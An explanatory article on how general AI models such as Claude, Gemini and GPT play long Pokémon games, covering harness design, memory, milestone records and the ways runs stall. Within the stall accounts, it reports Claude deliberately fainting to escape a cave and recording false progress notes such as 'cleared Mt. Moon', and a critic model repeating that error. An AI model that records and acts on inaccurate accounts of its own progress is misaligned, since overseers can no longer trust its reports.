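# What general AI models' game play reveals about planning and long-horizon persistence

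## How does a language model play a long game, and why treat the result as evidence?

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are programs trained on vast amounts of text, and usually images, to continue whatever text they receive. Most people use them as chatbots, but since February 2025 developers have also had them play long video games live on the streaming site Twitch, usually *Pokémon Red*, a Nintendo game from 1996. As far as the public knows, none of these models was trained for the game. Finishing it takes tens of thousands of decisions, many of which depend on earlier ones. Researchers, journalists and hobbyists have therefore treated the runs as evidence of how well a general-purpose model plans and whether it can keep working on one task for days or weeks.

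The strongest specialised game-playing programs practised a single game on an enormous scale. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025) contrasts such programs, some of which have played the equivalent of hundreds of years, with Claude, which started Pokémon knowing little more than the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them. Any skill Claude shows has to come from general abilities such as reading a screen, working out what to do next and keeping track of what has already happened.

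### One turn of the loop

A language model produces text, so it needs another program to turn that text into actions in a game. This program, the harness, also shows the model the game and manages its memory. Some writers call it a scaffold. A model that repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action and sees the result is called an agent.

David Hershey, the Anthropic engineer behind the first Pokémon stream, has published a minimal harness and describes its loop in *Claude Plays Pokemon*. The harness takes a screenshot from an emulator, a program that imitates the Game Boy console, and reads some of the game's state from the emulated console's memory. It sends both to Claude, which replies with an explanation and a command. The harness executes the command and repeats the process with a new screenshot.

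In early 2025, michaelyliu6, a viewer who analyzed the first version of the public stream, found that the state text listed the player's exact position (such as a floor of the Mt. Moon cave, with coordinates), money, badges, items, and the health and remaining moves of every Pokémon on the team. An overlay on the screenshot marked which squares the character could walk on. Claude typically replied with a paragraph of reasoning and then an input. In one reply that Engadget reproduced, Claude noted that it had run into a wild Zubat (a bat) on the way to a particular square and that fleeing would save resources. Claude could also name a square on the screen and have a navigation tool in the harness walk the character there. The model receives nothing between screenshots, so it doesn't see the character move or hear it bump into a tree.

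Writers call one pass through this loop a step, a turn or an action. The amount of play in a step varies. In July 2026 the blogger qingze ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a purpose-built harness (*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*), and the model averaged 3.3 button presses per step. On the early Claude stream, a whole paragraph of reasoning often led to a single press. Step counts are therefore comparable only between runs on the same harness. qingze's harness also left out much of what Hershey's supplied. It sent the screenshot and the model's own notes, with no maps, coordinates or other data from the game's memory, a setup known as vision-only.

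### Why the game outgrows the model's memory

The model retains nothing between steps. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Claude cannot see earlier turns unless the harness sends them again, so every request must include the history and the new screenshot. That history must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text and images a model can process at once.

A full record of play soon outgrows the model's context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). michaelyliu6 gives 200,000 tokens as the window of the Claude model on the first stream. In qingze's billing records, a typical step added about 1,070 tokens, which would fill that window in fewer than 190 steps. Hershey, in MLOps Community's podcast interview *Claude Plays Pokémon* (2025), counted 16,884 actions in the stream's first three days. If each action added roughly as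 many tokens as qingze's steps did, those three days produced about 18 million tokens, 90 times the size of the window. Windows have grown since then, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) gives up to 1 million tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but a playthrough of tens of thousands of steps would still overflow that window many times.

Harness builders combine two methods to deal with this. The first is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so the model can continue. Hershey's harness let Claude take 30 actions, had it summarise them, cleared the record and repeated the cycle. qingze's did the same every 20 steps. It prompted the model for a short account of where the character was, what had and hadn't worked, and the next objective, then deleted all the old screenshots.

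Summaries of summaries lose detail, and a summary that tries to keep everything grows too long. So the harness also gives the model somewhere to write notes that it can reread after its history is gone. In Hershey's version this was a "knowledge base" inside the prompt, which Claude could add to, edit or delete from. michaelyliu6 saw four sections in it, for current status, progress, objectives and inventory. qingze supplied only a blank page that the model had to rewrite in full, so with each update it had to choose what to keep. *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous account of running three companies' models on an extended version of Hershey's starter code, calls this combination of history, summaries and notes the "standard trick" and judges that it solves most of the memory problem. The remaining difficulty is that a model with no sense of elapsed time can't notice that a puzzle took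 hours, so it may never write down the solution.

The content of a model's notes matters a great deal. Anthropic compared the notes of two Claude models after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got no further than the second town and had spread its notes over 31 files, two of them almost identical and both about caterpillar Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and 10 files sorted into directories, including one of lessons from its failures. Bad notes do lasting harm because the model has little else to check them against. In *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, Julian Bradshaw and a friend (2025) likened Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on written reminders. They reported that one false entry could spoil days of play.

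### What the game asks of a player

In *Pokémon Red*, the player is a child who leaves a small town with one tame monster, or Pokémon, catches and trains others, and uses them in turn-based battles. Eight towns have a gym, and beating its leader earns a badge. A player with all eight badges can enter a final league of four elite trainers and a champion. The player can pass obstacles between the gyms only with the right item or after talking to the right character. Some obstacles require hidden moves, which the player finds and teaches to a Pokémon. Cut removes small trees, Surf crosses water, and Strength pushes boulders. A ship's captain gives the player Cut, for example, but the player can board the ship only after visiting a character named Bill.

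The dungeons hold most of the puzzles. Viridian Forest and Mt. Moon are mazes near the start. The hideout of Team Rocket, a criminal gang, has floor tiles that send the character spinning in a fixed direction. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (Bradshaw and a friend, 2026) describes the later dungeons: Silph Co., a many-floored office building where a key card lies in an out-of-the-way spot; the Safari Zone, which hides the way to get the moves Surf and Strength and limits the number of steps per visit; a mansion whose switches open some barriers and close others; and Victory Road, a cave where the player must push boulders onto floor switches.

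The order is only partly fixed, so a player who cannot get into one gym can often do something else first. Defeat is also a small setback, because when every Pokémon on the team has fainted, the player wakes up at a healing centre and goes on. A child might need 20 to 40 hours to finish. michaelyliu6 puts the average human playthrough at about 26 hours, excluding players who gave up.

This structure provides a built-in measure of progress. A badge, a key item or the exit of a dungeon is a milestone, a fixed point in the story that shows how far a run has come. The structure also makes failure visible as a stall, a long stretch in which the model keeps acting but reaches no new milestone.

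### A side project at Anthropic

Claude Plays Pokémon began in June 2024. Hershey's job was to help Anthropic's customers build agents, and he wanted a way to experiment with building some himself. A colleague had already tried connecting Claude to Pokémon, and Hershey chose the game because it looked like the most fun. Part of the inspiration was Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 experiment in which more than a million people controlled one game through a chat box. He returned to the project with each major Claude release and posted clips of the play for colleagues. He considered a public stream in late 2024 but judged that the model available then would not get far enough to be worth watching.

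Hershey's more serious purpose, he told Engadget, was to understand how Claude copes when it has to work "over a very long period of time". He explained to MLOps Community that most tests of language models consist of one prompt and one reply that is right or wrong. Very few check whether a model can take in new information, try something else and make progress, because ten hours of work is hard to grade. Progress in Pokémon is easier to grade, since beating a gym leader takes about ten hours of coherent play. Hershey kept the help modest because programming a route through the game would have tested whether Claude follows instructions, which he already knew it does.

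Anthropic made the project public in February 2025, at the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) charted the milestones that successive Claude models reached against the number of actions they took. The oldest never left the house where the story begins, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges. Anthropic expected this ability to stay focused on an open-ended goal to have effects "far beyond playing games". It was advertising a product when it published the chart, which is a good reason to want runs by other people too.

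Other streams followed within weeks. An independent developer started Gemini Plays Pokémon on the sister game *Pokémon Blue*, and Gemini finished it in May 2025, a year before Claude finished *Red*. In June, Nintendo Life (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3, playing *Red* on a GPT stream, had needed 80 hours to win its first two badges. Each stream had its own harness, so the three results can't be compared directly. Repeating a run is also expensive. *Research Notes* reports a cost of about $30 per 2,000 steps, enough for a typical model to choose its first Pokémon and reach the next town. Much of the evidence therefore consists of single long runs that people watched closely, with few controlled comparisons.

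### What observers disagree about

Observers disagree about whether a model that circles a cave for three days in a game has a weakness that would also make it fail on a long job at work. In 2025, michaelyliu6 argued that it does. Claude reasoned well within a battle but was poor at setting priorities and changing course, which michaelyliu6 took as a sign that current training may lack something basic to goal-directed behaviour. *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* (2026), from NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, reports a broader argument that an AI that cannot handle an unfamiliar game, which is a controlled and simplified world, will probably not cope with the real one. Anthropic's launch post also linked games to work, but treated game play as a hopeful sign. A programmer who commented on *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* doubted the link, having found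 that the same model could write a thousand lines of good code in a day with some human review. The programmer suspected that poor vision explained much of its trouble in the game. People get stuck too, and Abram Brown of The Information recalled getting lost in Mt. Moon himself at the age of eight.

Opinions also differ on whether newer models reach more milestones as their general ability improves. Hershey told The Information that the game was a "more visceral way of seeing general improvement on intelligence". His colleague Dianne Na Penn, who led research for Anthropic's product team, argued that multiple-choice questions cannot show how well a model pursues a goal. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* (2026) defends the Claude stream as the best test of underlying progress because rival streams give their models much more help. Yet Bradshaw and the friend, who in 2025 also called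 the stream a "purer test", counted four Claude releases in a row that got no further in the story. Because other companies' models had won more quickly, they concluded that raw intelligence was not the only thing that affected the results, and perhaps not the most effective way to improve them. Hershey was unsure how long the game would stay useful. He told Engadget that a small gain in a few narrow skills might be enough to finish it, and then the benchmark would stop being interesting.

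The last dispute is over the choice of game. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, says in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* that games make interesting tests because they reflect so much of human thinking. But Bradshaw and the friend pointed out two problems with *Pokémon Red* in 2026. Its coarse pixel graphics test eyesight as much as reasoning, and the internet is full of walkthroughs. These were evidently in the models' training data, which means the test is contaminated: the models were trained on its answers. qingze found that, 141 steps before Fable 5 received one item, it had already written down which city to visit, whom to see and what to collect. Companies might also train on the game deliberately once it became famous. A reader of the 2026 post raised this possibility about Claude's eventual win, and another replied that Anthropic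 would surely have done so sooner, but neither had direct evidence. The researchers in the NYU article would instead test general skill at games, by which they mean learning a new game from scratch, with no earlier exposure to it, in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours.

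## How far has each generation of models got?

Claude has the longest public record in Pokémon, nearly all of it on *Red* with Hershey's harness, which he changed often but kept fairly simple. On their streams, Gemini and GPT finished their first games within months and moved on to longer ones.

In the table, a "light" harness is one like Hershey's. A "fuller" one typically adds route-finding tools and a map that fills in as the model explores. A dash marks a missing figure. Because the harnesses differ, the step counts can't be used to rank the models.

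| Model | When | Game | Harness | Furthest milestone | Steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.0 Sonnet | by Feb 2025 | Red | light | never left the first house | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | by Feb 2025 | Red | light | second town | 14,000 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | Red | light | 3 badges | about 35,000 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | May 2025 | Blue | fuller, changed during the run | finished | 106,505 | 813 |
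| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | mid-2025 | Blue | fuller, fixed | finished | – | 406.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 | May–Nov 2025 | Red | light | no further than 3.7 Sonnet | – | – |
| o3 | mid-2025 | Red | fuller | finished | 18,184 | – |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Red | fuller | finished | 6,470 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | late 2025 | Crystal | fairly minimal, with a map | finished | 9,454 | 108 |
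| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | Crystal | fuller | finished, no battle lost | 24,178 | about 400 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | Red | light | 8 badges, Victory Road | 230,000 | about 1,400 (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | from Feb 2026 | Red | light | Victory Road | about 30,000 to get there | – |
| Gemini, version unclear | about Mar 2026 | Blue | close to light | finished | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Red | light, with new tools | finished | – | – |
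| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | FireRed | vision-only | finished | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 | Oct 2026 | Blue | the same for all | first badge | – | – |

Claude's progress came in bursts. From February to November 2025, no Claude model got further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. Opus 4.5 then won the five remaining badges in about ten weeks. Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 stalled at Victory Road, the cave before the final league. Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, less than six months after the plateau ended. The first Gemini model and the first GPT model to attempt a long public run both finished, so the Gemini and GPT streams show no such plateau.

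### Nine months at three badges

Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned three badges, and a competitor gave the same count. In spring 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, who led product work on Google's AI Studio, announced that Gemini had earned a fifth badge and that the next best model had three, though with a different harness. BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue* quotes his post.

Anthropic's next models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The stream relaunched with Claude 4 on 22 May 2025, according to *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the information page of the rival stream. The launch came with a claim that Claude 4 had played *Pokémon Red* by itself for 24 hours. iPhone in Canada's *Anthropic’s Claude 4 AI Plays Pokémon Red Solo for 24 Hours* (2025), which took the story from Wired, presented this as a key example of progress in complex reasoning and long-term planning.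 But the duration doesn't show how far Claude got, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already kept the public stream going for three days in February.

On the stream, the Claude 4 models got no further in the story than 3.7 Sonnet had, and neither did Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025. The Team Rocket hideout and the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, stopped them for months. Bradshaw and the friend, who followed the stream closely, reported that Hershey did nothing substantial to help the models past either obstacle.

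The plateau is well documented because many people watched the models play in public. It applies only to milestones. Bradshaw and the friend also noticed that the later models reached the sticking point faster than the earlier ones, which a count of badges doesn't show. Nobody published a matched set of runs for the four models, so the size of that gain is unknown.

### From the hideout to the final league

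Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, was the first Claude to get the key to the lift in the Rocket hideout, and it later found its way into Erika's gym. Two weeks after the release, it had taken 48,854 steps over more than 300 hours and was searching Silph Co., the office building with the hidden key card. By early February 2026, at about 230,000 steps, it had all eight badges and was pushing boulders in Victory Road. At its earlier pace of roughly 160 steps an hour, that would take about 1,400 hours, or two months of continuous play, which is consistent with the dates.

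Opus 4.5 spent about 70% of those steps in two buildings, about 50,000 in Silph Co. and 112,000 in the mansion on Cinnabar Island. Getting to Silph Co. took 29,000, and the Safari Zone, which viewers had been dreading, took only 8,000.

The harness had changed as well as the model. Hershey had added support for the Surf move, which no earlier Claude had got far enough to need, and removed a number of tailored prompts. He had also labelled the spinning floor tiles as obstructions and made the harness wait for the character to stop spinning before taking a screenshot. Bradshaw and the friend judged that the last two changes made the hideout easier, though far from trivial. The harness changes probably helped end the plateau, but no older model has been run on the newer harness, so the size of their effect is unknown.

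Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 on the stream in February 2026 and started the game again. It reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5, but got stuck there as Opus 4.5 had. It solved the first of the cave's boulder puzzles largely by trying every available square, and was still in the cave months later.

Claude Opus 4.7 got through the cave and beat the final league in May 2026, after a couple of attempts at the league. Hershey had given it two new tools, one for zooming in on part of the screen and one for saving screenshots to look at later. The harness also let it queue more button presses per step, so its step count would be lower than in earlier runs even if it had pressed just as many buttons. Viewers who compared the runs disagreed about how much the new tools mattered.

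### Gemini and GPT finish early

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* on 2 May 2025, in the first run of Gemini Plays Pokémon, a project by the independent developer Joel Zhang. The run took 813 hours, or almost 34 days, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Zhang altered the harness during the run. In a defence quoted in the post *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, he said that his changes improved the model's general decision-making and that he gave it no walkthroughs. The closest he came to an exception was telling Gemini that it had to talk to a certain guard twice to get the lift key in the Rocket hideout, which he put down to a bug in the original game.

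Zhang then set out to run the game again without interruptions. He began on 17 May and restarted on 22 May because viewers wanted to watch Gemini and Claude 4 side by side. With the harness fixed, the second run took 406.5 hours, half the 813 hours of the first. Sources give either figure for Gemini's win, depending on which run they mean. The second run is the cleaner result, but it does not isolate the effect of the harness, because Zhang had also moved to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two runs are too few to rule out luck.

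On the GPT stream, OpenAI's o3 finished *Pokémon Red* in 18,184 steps, and GPT-5 finished it in 6,470, about 64% fewer, in August 2025. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports both figures but treats them as the number of steps the main character walked, when they are turns of the loop. It also equates steps with time, but a model that thinks longer at each turn can use fewer steps and still take more hours. These runs are the closest thing in the GPT record to a comparison between generations on one game, and the comparison holds only if the harness stayed much the same between them.

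Both families moved on to *Pokémon Crystal*, a longer sequel with 16 badges across two regions. GPT-5.1 finished it in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, using a harness that Bradshaw and the friend called fairly minimal. They estimated that 108 hours was about three times as long as a human player needs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run on the shorter *Blue* had taken more than 30 times as long as an average person would.

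Zhang also raced Gemini 3 Pro against Gemini 2.5 Pro on *Crystal*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, which summarises his results, reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges, beat the league, and then beat Red, the game's hidden last opponent, in a seven-hour battle. It took 17 days and 1.88 billion tokens, and did not lose a battle. At that point Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges, and Zhang projected that it would need 69 days and more than 15 billion tokens in total to finish. If that projection from only four badges is right, Gemini 3 Pro was about four times as fast and used about an eighth as many tokens.

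The news site Aigazine instead reports that both models finished, Gemini 3 Pro after about 24,178 turns and Gemini 2.5 Pro after about 42,108. The four-badge version is more credible because it comes from a summary of Zhang's own account, and nobody would need to project a finishing date for a model that had already finished. The 24,178 figure for Gemini 3 Pro may still be right, but Aigazine is the only source for it.

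Zhang later removed parts of the harness in stages, and around March 2026 a Gemini model finished *Blue* without the map, the ready-made helpers for route-finding and boulder puzzles, or the data on which squares were walkable. It could still write its own programs to find routes. Bradshaw and the friend considered this setup comparable to Claude's, though they could find only one public record of the run. If they are right, a Gemini model with roughly the same help as Claude finished about two months earlier.

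### Fable 5 and *FireRed*

*Pokémon FireRed* is a 2004 remake of *Red* with the same region, gyms and main plot but more detailed graphics. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first generally available model in a tier above its Opus models. Anthropic announced in the launch post that the model had played *FireRed* from start to finish using only raw screenshots, with "no maps, navigation aids, or extra game-state information". The post included a time-lapse video of the run, less than a minute long.

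In the video's caption, Anthropic also wrote that its older models had needed "a complex helper harness" to play Pokémon at all. Elsewhere in the announcement, in a sentence quoted by the blogger Qingze Hu, it wrote that they had struggled with *FireRed* even when a harness gave them extra tools.

These claims are hard to check. Anthropic didn't say how many steps or hours the Fable 5 run took, so outsiders can't tell whether the model progressed steadily or got stuck for long periods. They also can't compare the run with older models' attempts, because the public record of those is on *Red*, which Opus 4.7 had finished the month before with Hershey's harness. The word "complex" is also odd if Anthropic meant that harness, since the people who watched the stream most closely valued it for being simple. Perhaps both descriptions are fair, because Hershey's harness gave the model far less help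 than the early Gemini one but far more than screenshots alone would.

Some independent evidence supports the vision-only part of the claim. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports a second run, after the *FireRed* run of July 2026, on a game set in a different region. On 7 August, Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of *Sapphire* in one uninterrupted session of 2,000 turns, which took 7 hours and 11 minutes and cost $93.87. The model progressed faster than it had in *FireRed*, even though Hu had deleted the advice on how many buttons to press. The session shows that Fable 5 can play from screenshots for hours, but because Hu capped it at 2,000 turns, it cannot confirm that the model finishes games that way.

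### Since July 2026

As of early December 2026, no full Pokémon playthrough by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 was publicly known. The recent evidence on new models comes from shorter tests and runs on other games.

The most useful of these is *SpeedrunBench* (2026), published in October, which measures how quickly models get through games, using the same harness for each. On *Pokémon Blue*, Claude Opus 5 earned the first badge after 160,021 frames (roughly 45 minutes of game time, at about 60 frames a second), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after 283,474 (79 minutes) and xAI's Grok 4.6 after 477,140 (2 hours 13 minutes). The human world record is about 11 minutes. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, stalled before the first badge, after receiving the Pokédex, an electronic encyclopedia of Pokémon.

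A shared harness removes the main problem in comparing the livestreams, and counting frames shows differences between models that all complete the task. But the first badge comes early in the game, so the results show which models start quickly and very little about the late dungeons, where Claude spent most of its time.

Smaller models can still fail near the beginning. *GameBoyWorlds* (September 2026) describes an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash that cleared several milestones in *Pokémon Red* and then got stuck when its long-term memory failed. The agent kept trying to choose a first Pokémon although it already had one.

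Also in September, a system called Jev finished *Red* in under a week. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes it as a decision model that picks from a list of choices. Jev is not a language model, but Claude Opus 5 coached it through its dead ends. Jev is not in the table because the win belongs partly to a language model that did not control the game.

The longest recent run by a new general model was on *Portal*, a puzzle game in which the player moves through 3D rooms by opening linked doorways in walls and floors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, completed it in early September. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 3,336 tool calls (requests from the model to the harness) and cost $571 at OpenAI's list prices. The game was paused while the model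 thought, and the harness supplied the player's position along with screenshots. The video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut out, so Astra spent about 22 of the 24 hours thinking. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who set up the run, warned against treating it as a benchmark.

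## How do models get stuck for days or weeks?

Models progress unevenly through long Pokémon runs. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, spent most of its steps in two buildings. The Claude stream showed the model's reasoning at every step, so viewers could follow what it was trying to do when it got stuck. Viewers' accounts and Google's report on Gemini point to five main ways that models get stuck.

| What goes wrong | Main episode | Model | Length |
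|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats a failed plan without noticing | Mt. Moon | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 hours, roughly 17,000 steps |
| It acts on a false belief | Silph Co. | Claude Opus 4.5 | just over 50,000 steps |
| It fixates on a goal that seems close | Erika's gym, Rocket hideout | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 8,000 and 9,000 steps |
| It loses track of cause and effect | Cinnabar Mansion | Claude Opus 4.5 | 112,000 steps |
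| Errors fill its context, or it "panics" | The search for the Tea | Gemini 2.5 Pro | many hours |

Several of these usually occur together, and most stalls involve a false belief. "Belief" here means only a claim that the model keeps writing and acting on.

### Repetition in Mt. Moon

Mt. Moon is a cave with a few levels on the way to the second gym. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get through it on the stream's second run, according to *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, a post written during the third. Claude tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, inched along solid walls looking for exits, and kept taking a nearby wrong route instead of the longer right one. On the third run, Claude got through in 69 hours, or roughly 17,000 actions at the post's estimated rate of about 12,000 every 48 hours.

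Much of that time went into what viewers called the blackout strategy. A blackout is a defeat that returns the player to a healing centre. The blogger justismills describes how Claude blacked out in the cave, woke up at the centre before the cave, and concluded that it had come out on the far side. Claude added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achieved goals and deleted its notes on the routes through the cave. The game's map may have contributed to the mistake. One viewer pointed out that the roads on either side of the cave are both called Route 4, and Claude knew that Route 4 leads to Cerulean.

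Claude then searched outside the cave for a road to Cerulean that didn't exist. Whenever it wandered back into the cave, it decided it had gone backwards and let its whole team faint on purpose to return to the centre. It wrote a strategy file for this and blacked out at least eight times in a row. Each blackout seemed to work because Claude woke up at a centre it had recorded as lying beyond the cave, so no outcome could have shown it that the plan was wrong.

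The harness at the time included a critic, a second call to Claude that reviewed the main model's recent play and gave it advice. The critic insisted that Claude had beaten Mt. Moon. A viewer reported that the same critic later recognised that Claude was in a loop, and Claude went through the cave. *Research Notes* similarly found that a critic helped on balance in its own runs, but sometimes picked up a hallucination from the main conversation and passed it on. A critic that reads the same false record as the player has little to check it against. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) treats this as a general hazard for agents that judge their own work. Their logs fill with signs of progress, and when their judgement is unreliable, more rounds of work can produce only "elaborate stagnation".

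Claude's deliberate fainting became recognizable as a mistake only when Claude did it repeatedly. Engadget counted it among Claude's more novel solutions, and a viewer who saw only one blackout might well have agreed, since fainting is a quick way out of a cave.

Later that spring, Claude was back in Mt. Moon and stuck in a simpler loop. It would get lost, have its Diglett, a mole-like Pokémon, use the move Dig to return to the entrance, and start again. *Research Notes* reports that this happened more than 100 times.

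Two features of the setup help explain why Claude didn't notice. First, the harness periodically clears the detailed record, so a cycle that takes hours is never in the model's context all at once. The model can recognise the cycle only if earlier summaries mention the previous rounds. Second, a long record may itself encourage loops. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes how Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans once its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, though Google called this evidence anecdotal.

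Reminders alone helped only a little. In *Research Notes*, the harness marked the squares where the model had recently been, and after a long time without progress it labelled every square the model had ever visited. Claude mostly ignored these marks. It did better in Viridian Forest after the prompt advised a "depth-first search", which means following one path to its end before backing up to the last untried branch. Claude made a credible attempt at this but lost confidence just short of the exit.

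Viewers disagreed about how unusual it is to get stuck like this. One commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* couldn't get out of the game's first room at the age of eight or nine, because the player has to stand on the mat and press down to leave. Another argued that people notice failure sooner. Walking and fighting soon become automatic for a person, so repeated failures stand out, whereas Claude spends about as much time on a routine move as on a crucial one. People can also ask someone or look up the answer, which the stream doesn't allow. The children in these stories often had help, so their experience isn't directly comparable to Claude's.

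### A false belief at Silph Co.

Silph Co. has eleven floors, and its key card is an item on the ground. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, Opus 4.5 was the only Claude model convinced that items on the ground were worthless. It often failed to see them, although the harness labelled characters and items in text. When it did see the card, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It therefore kept rechecking floors, and the building was too large for it to keep good track of them. Many viewers had given up by the time Opus 4.5 picked up the card, on a trip that seemed no different from the others. The 50,000 steps took about two weeks at the run's usual pace of about 160 steps an hour.

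A model that retains nothing between steps can keep returning to the same idea for two weeks only if the harness keeps sending it text that contains the idea, such as its notes, or if its training leads it to the same conclusion every time. Bradshaw and the friend don't establish which happened at Silph Co. Training may have contributed, because a commenter on their post saw Opus 4.6 neglect items in a similar way after starting the game again from the beginning.

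The "cleared Mt. Moon" entry is a more certain case of a false note, because viewers could read it on the stream. Claude's previous run ended in much the same way. A viewer found that its knowledge base consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about its progress and where to go next. Claude had missed the visit to Bill that opens the way to the ship, and it kept searching the southern wall of Cerulean City. Hershey's team abandoned the run at 35,000 actions.

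*Research Notes* suggests why such entries last. The three models it tested were poor at separating what is definitely true from what is possible, and they gave more weight to text in their context than to the picture on the screen or their own knowledge of the game. All three knew that Professor Oak first appears in the grass north of the starting town, yet they often mistook an assistant in his laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of actions trying to make the conversation work.

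The models differed in how readily they gave up a mistake. OpenAI's o3 recorded the wrong position for the Poké Balls that hold the player's first Pokémon, and it searched the wrong part of the laboratory for hundreds of actions. It also mistook something else for a healing centre for 800 actions, which cost about $100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar mistakes but was more likely to stop and call its own earlier claims nonsense. This comparison is unusually fair because the harness was nearly the same for all the models, although it rests on one person's observations. It also shows that a better memory can hurt, since *Research Notes* judged o3 the best at recalling its context, including its errors.

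### What a false note costs

How long a model stays stuck can depend heavily on how likely it is to doubt its notes. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the notes contain the line "items on the ground are worthless", and one search of the building takes 500 steps. On each search, the model has a probability *p* of doubting the line and picking up the card. It then needs 1/*p* searches on average, so the expected stall is 500/*p* steps.

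- If the model doubts the note once in 100 passes, the expected stall is 500 × 100 = 50,000 steps.
- If it doubts the note once in 10 passes, the expected stall is 500 × 10 = 5,000 steps.

In this example, halving the steps per pass to 250 would still leave the model needing 25,000 steps if it rechecks the note only once in 100 passes. A small increase in how often a model rechecks its notes can therefore save more time than a large improvement in navigation.

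Luck also strongly affects how long a stall lasts. The chance that the model is still stuck after *n* passes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100, half of all stalls would end within 69 passes (34,500 steps), but one in twenty would last longer than 298 passes (149,000 steps). About one in ten would end within 10 passes (5,000 steps), which is the average for the model that doubts its notes ten times as often. We therefore can't infer much from one stall in one run about how readily a model doubts its notes, and most public Pokémon evidence consists of single runs.

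The calculation also assumes that *p* stays constant, but it may not. At Mt. Moon each blackout seemed to confirm the false entry, so *p* probably fell as the loop went on. It could rise instead if the model kept a count of its failed searches. Outside help would change the result most. The friend quoted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* guessed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have got ten times further with some human guidance about once an hour. At that model's pace of 250 steps an hour, it would receive guidance about twice during every pass of the illustration.

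A model that often questions its notes will also throw out true ones, so more doubt isn't always better. A model can also lose a useful note without doubting it. A commenter recalled that Opus 4.6 had recorded what a Victory Road switch looks like, which helped with the next puzzles, and then deleted the note while tidying its files.

### Fixation near the goal

A small tree that must be removed with Cut blocks the way to Erika's gym. Opus 4.5 circled the top of the gym for about four days (roughly 8,000 steps), looking for a way in. It had identified Cut as relevant, so it tried to cut through the roof. It eventually left for the Rocket hideout, and when it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost at once. The failed attempts had probably dropped out of its context by then. The tree had been in view earlier, but Opus 4.5 had been looking for an open path.

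In the hideout, Opus 4.5 had a rough idea of where the lift was, to the right of a spot it visited dozens of times. The only way on from that spot was over two spinning tiles on the left, away from the goal. Opus 4.5 seemed to notice those tiles on fewer than five visits, and it lost about 9,000 steps there. As the search dragged on, it began to mistake other things for the lift. It misidentified a plain grey wall, although it had seen the real lift earlier, and another time it reported finding the lift while looking at some tables. Near the goal it also kept trying to step onto green boxes, which it could usually tell apart from the spinning tiles.

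Bradshaw and the friend describe this as tunnel vision. When Opus 4.5 was close to what it believed was its goal, it seemed to hallucinate much more often and tended to see what it expected to find. People disagree about whether such errors begin with the model's vision or its reasoning, but poor vision alone would not explain why Claude confused the boxes and the tiles mainly near the goal.

Gemini got stuck in the same building for a similar reason. Google's report calls the pattern a "topological trap", in which the goal looks close and easy to reach but the only way there is a long detour. On one floor of the Rocket hideout, an item and the correct staircase are both to the south, but the player can reach them only by going the long way round. The report gives two more examples, a maze on Route 13 and a boulder puzzle in Victory Road.

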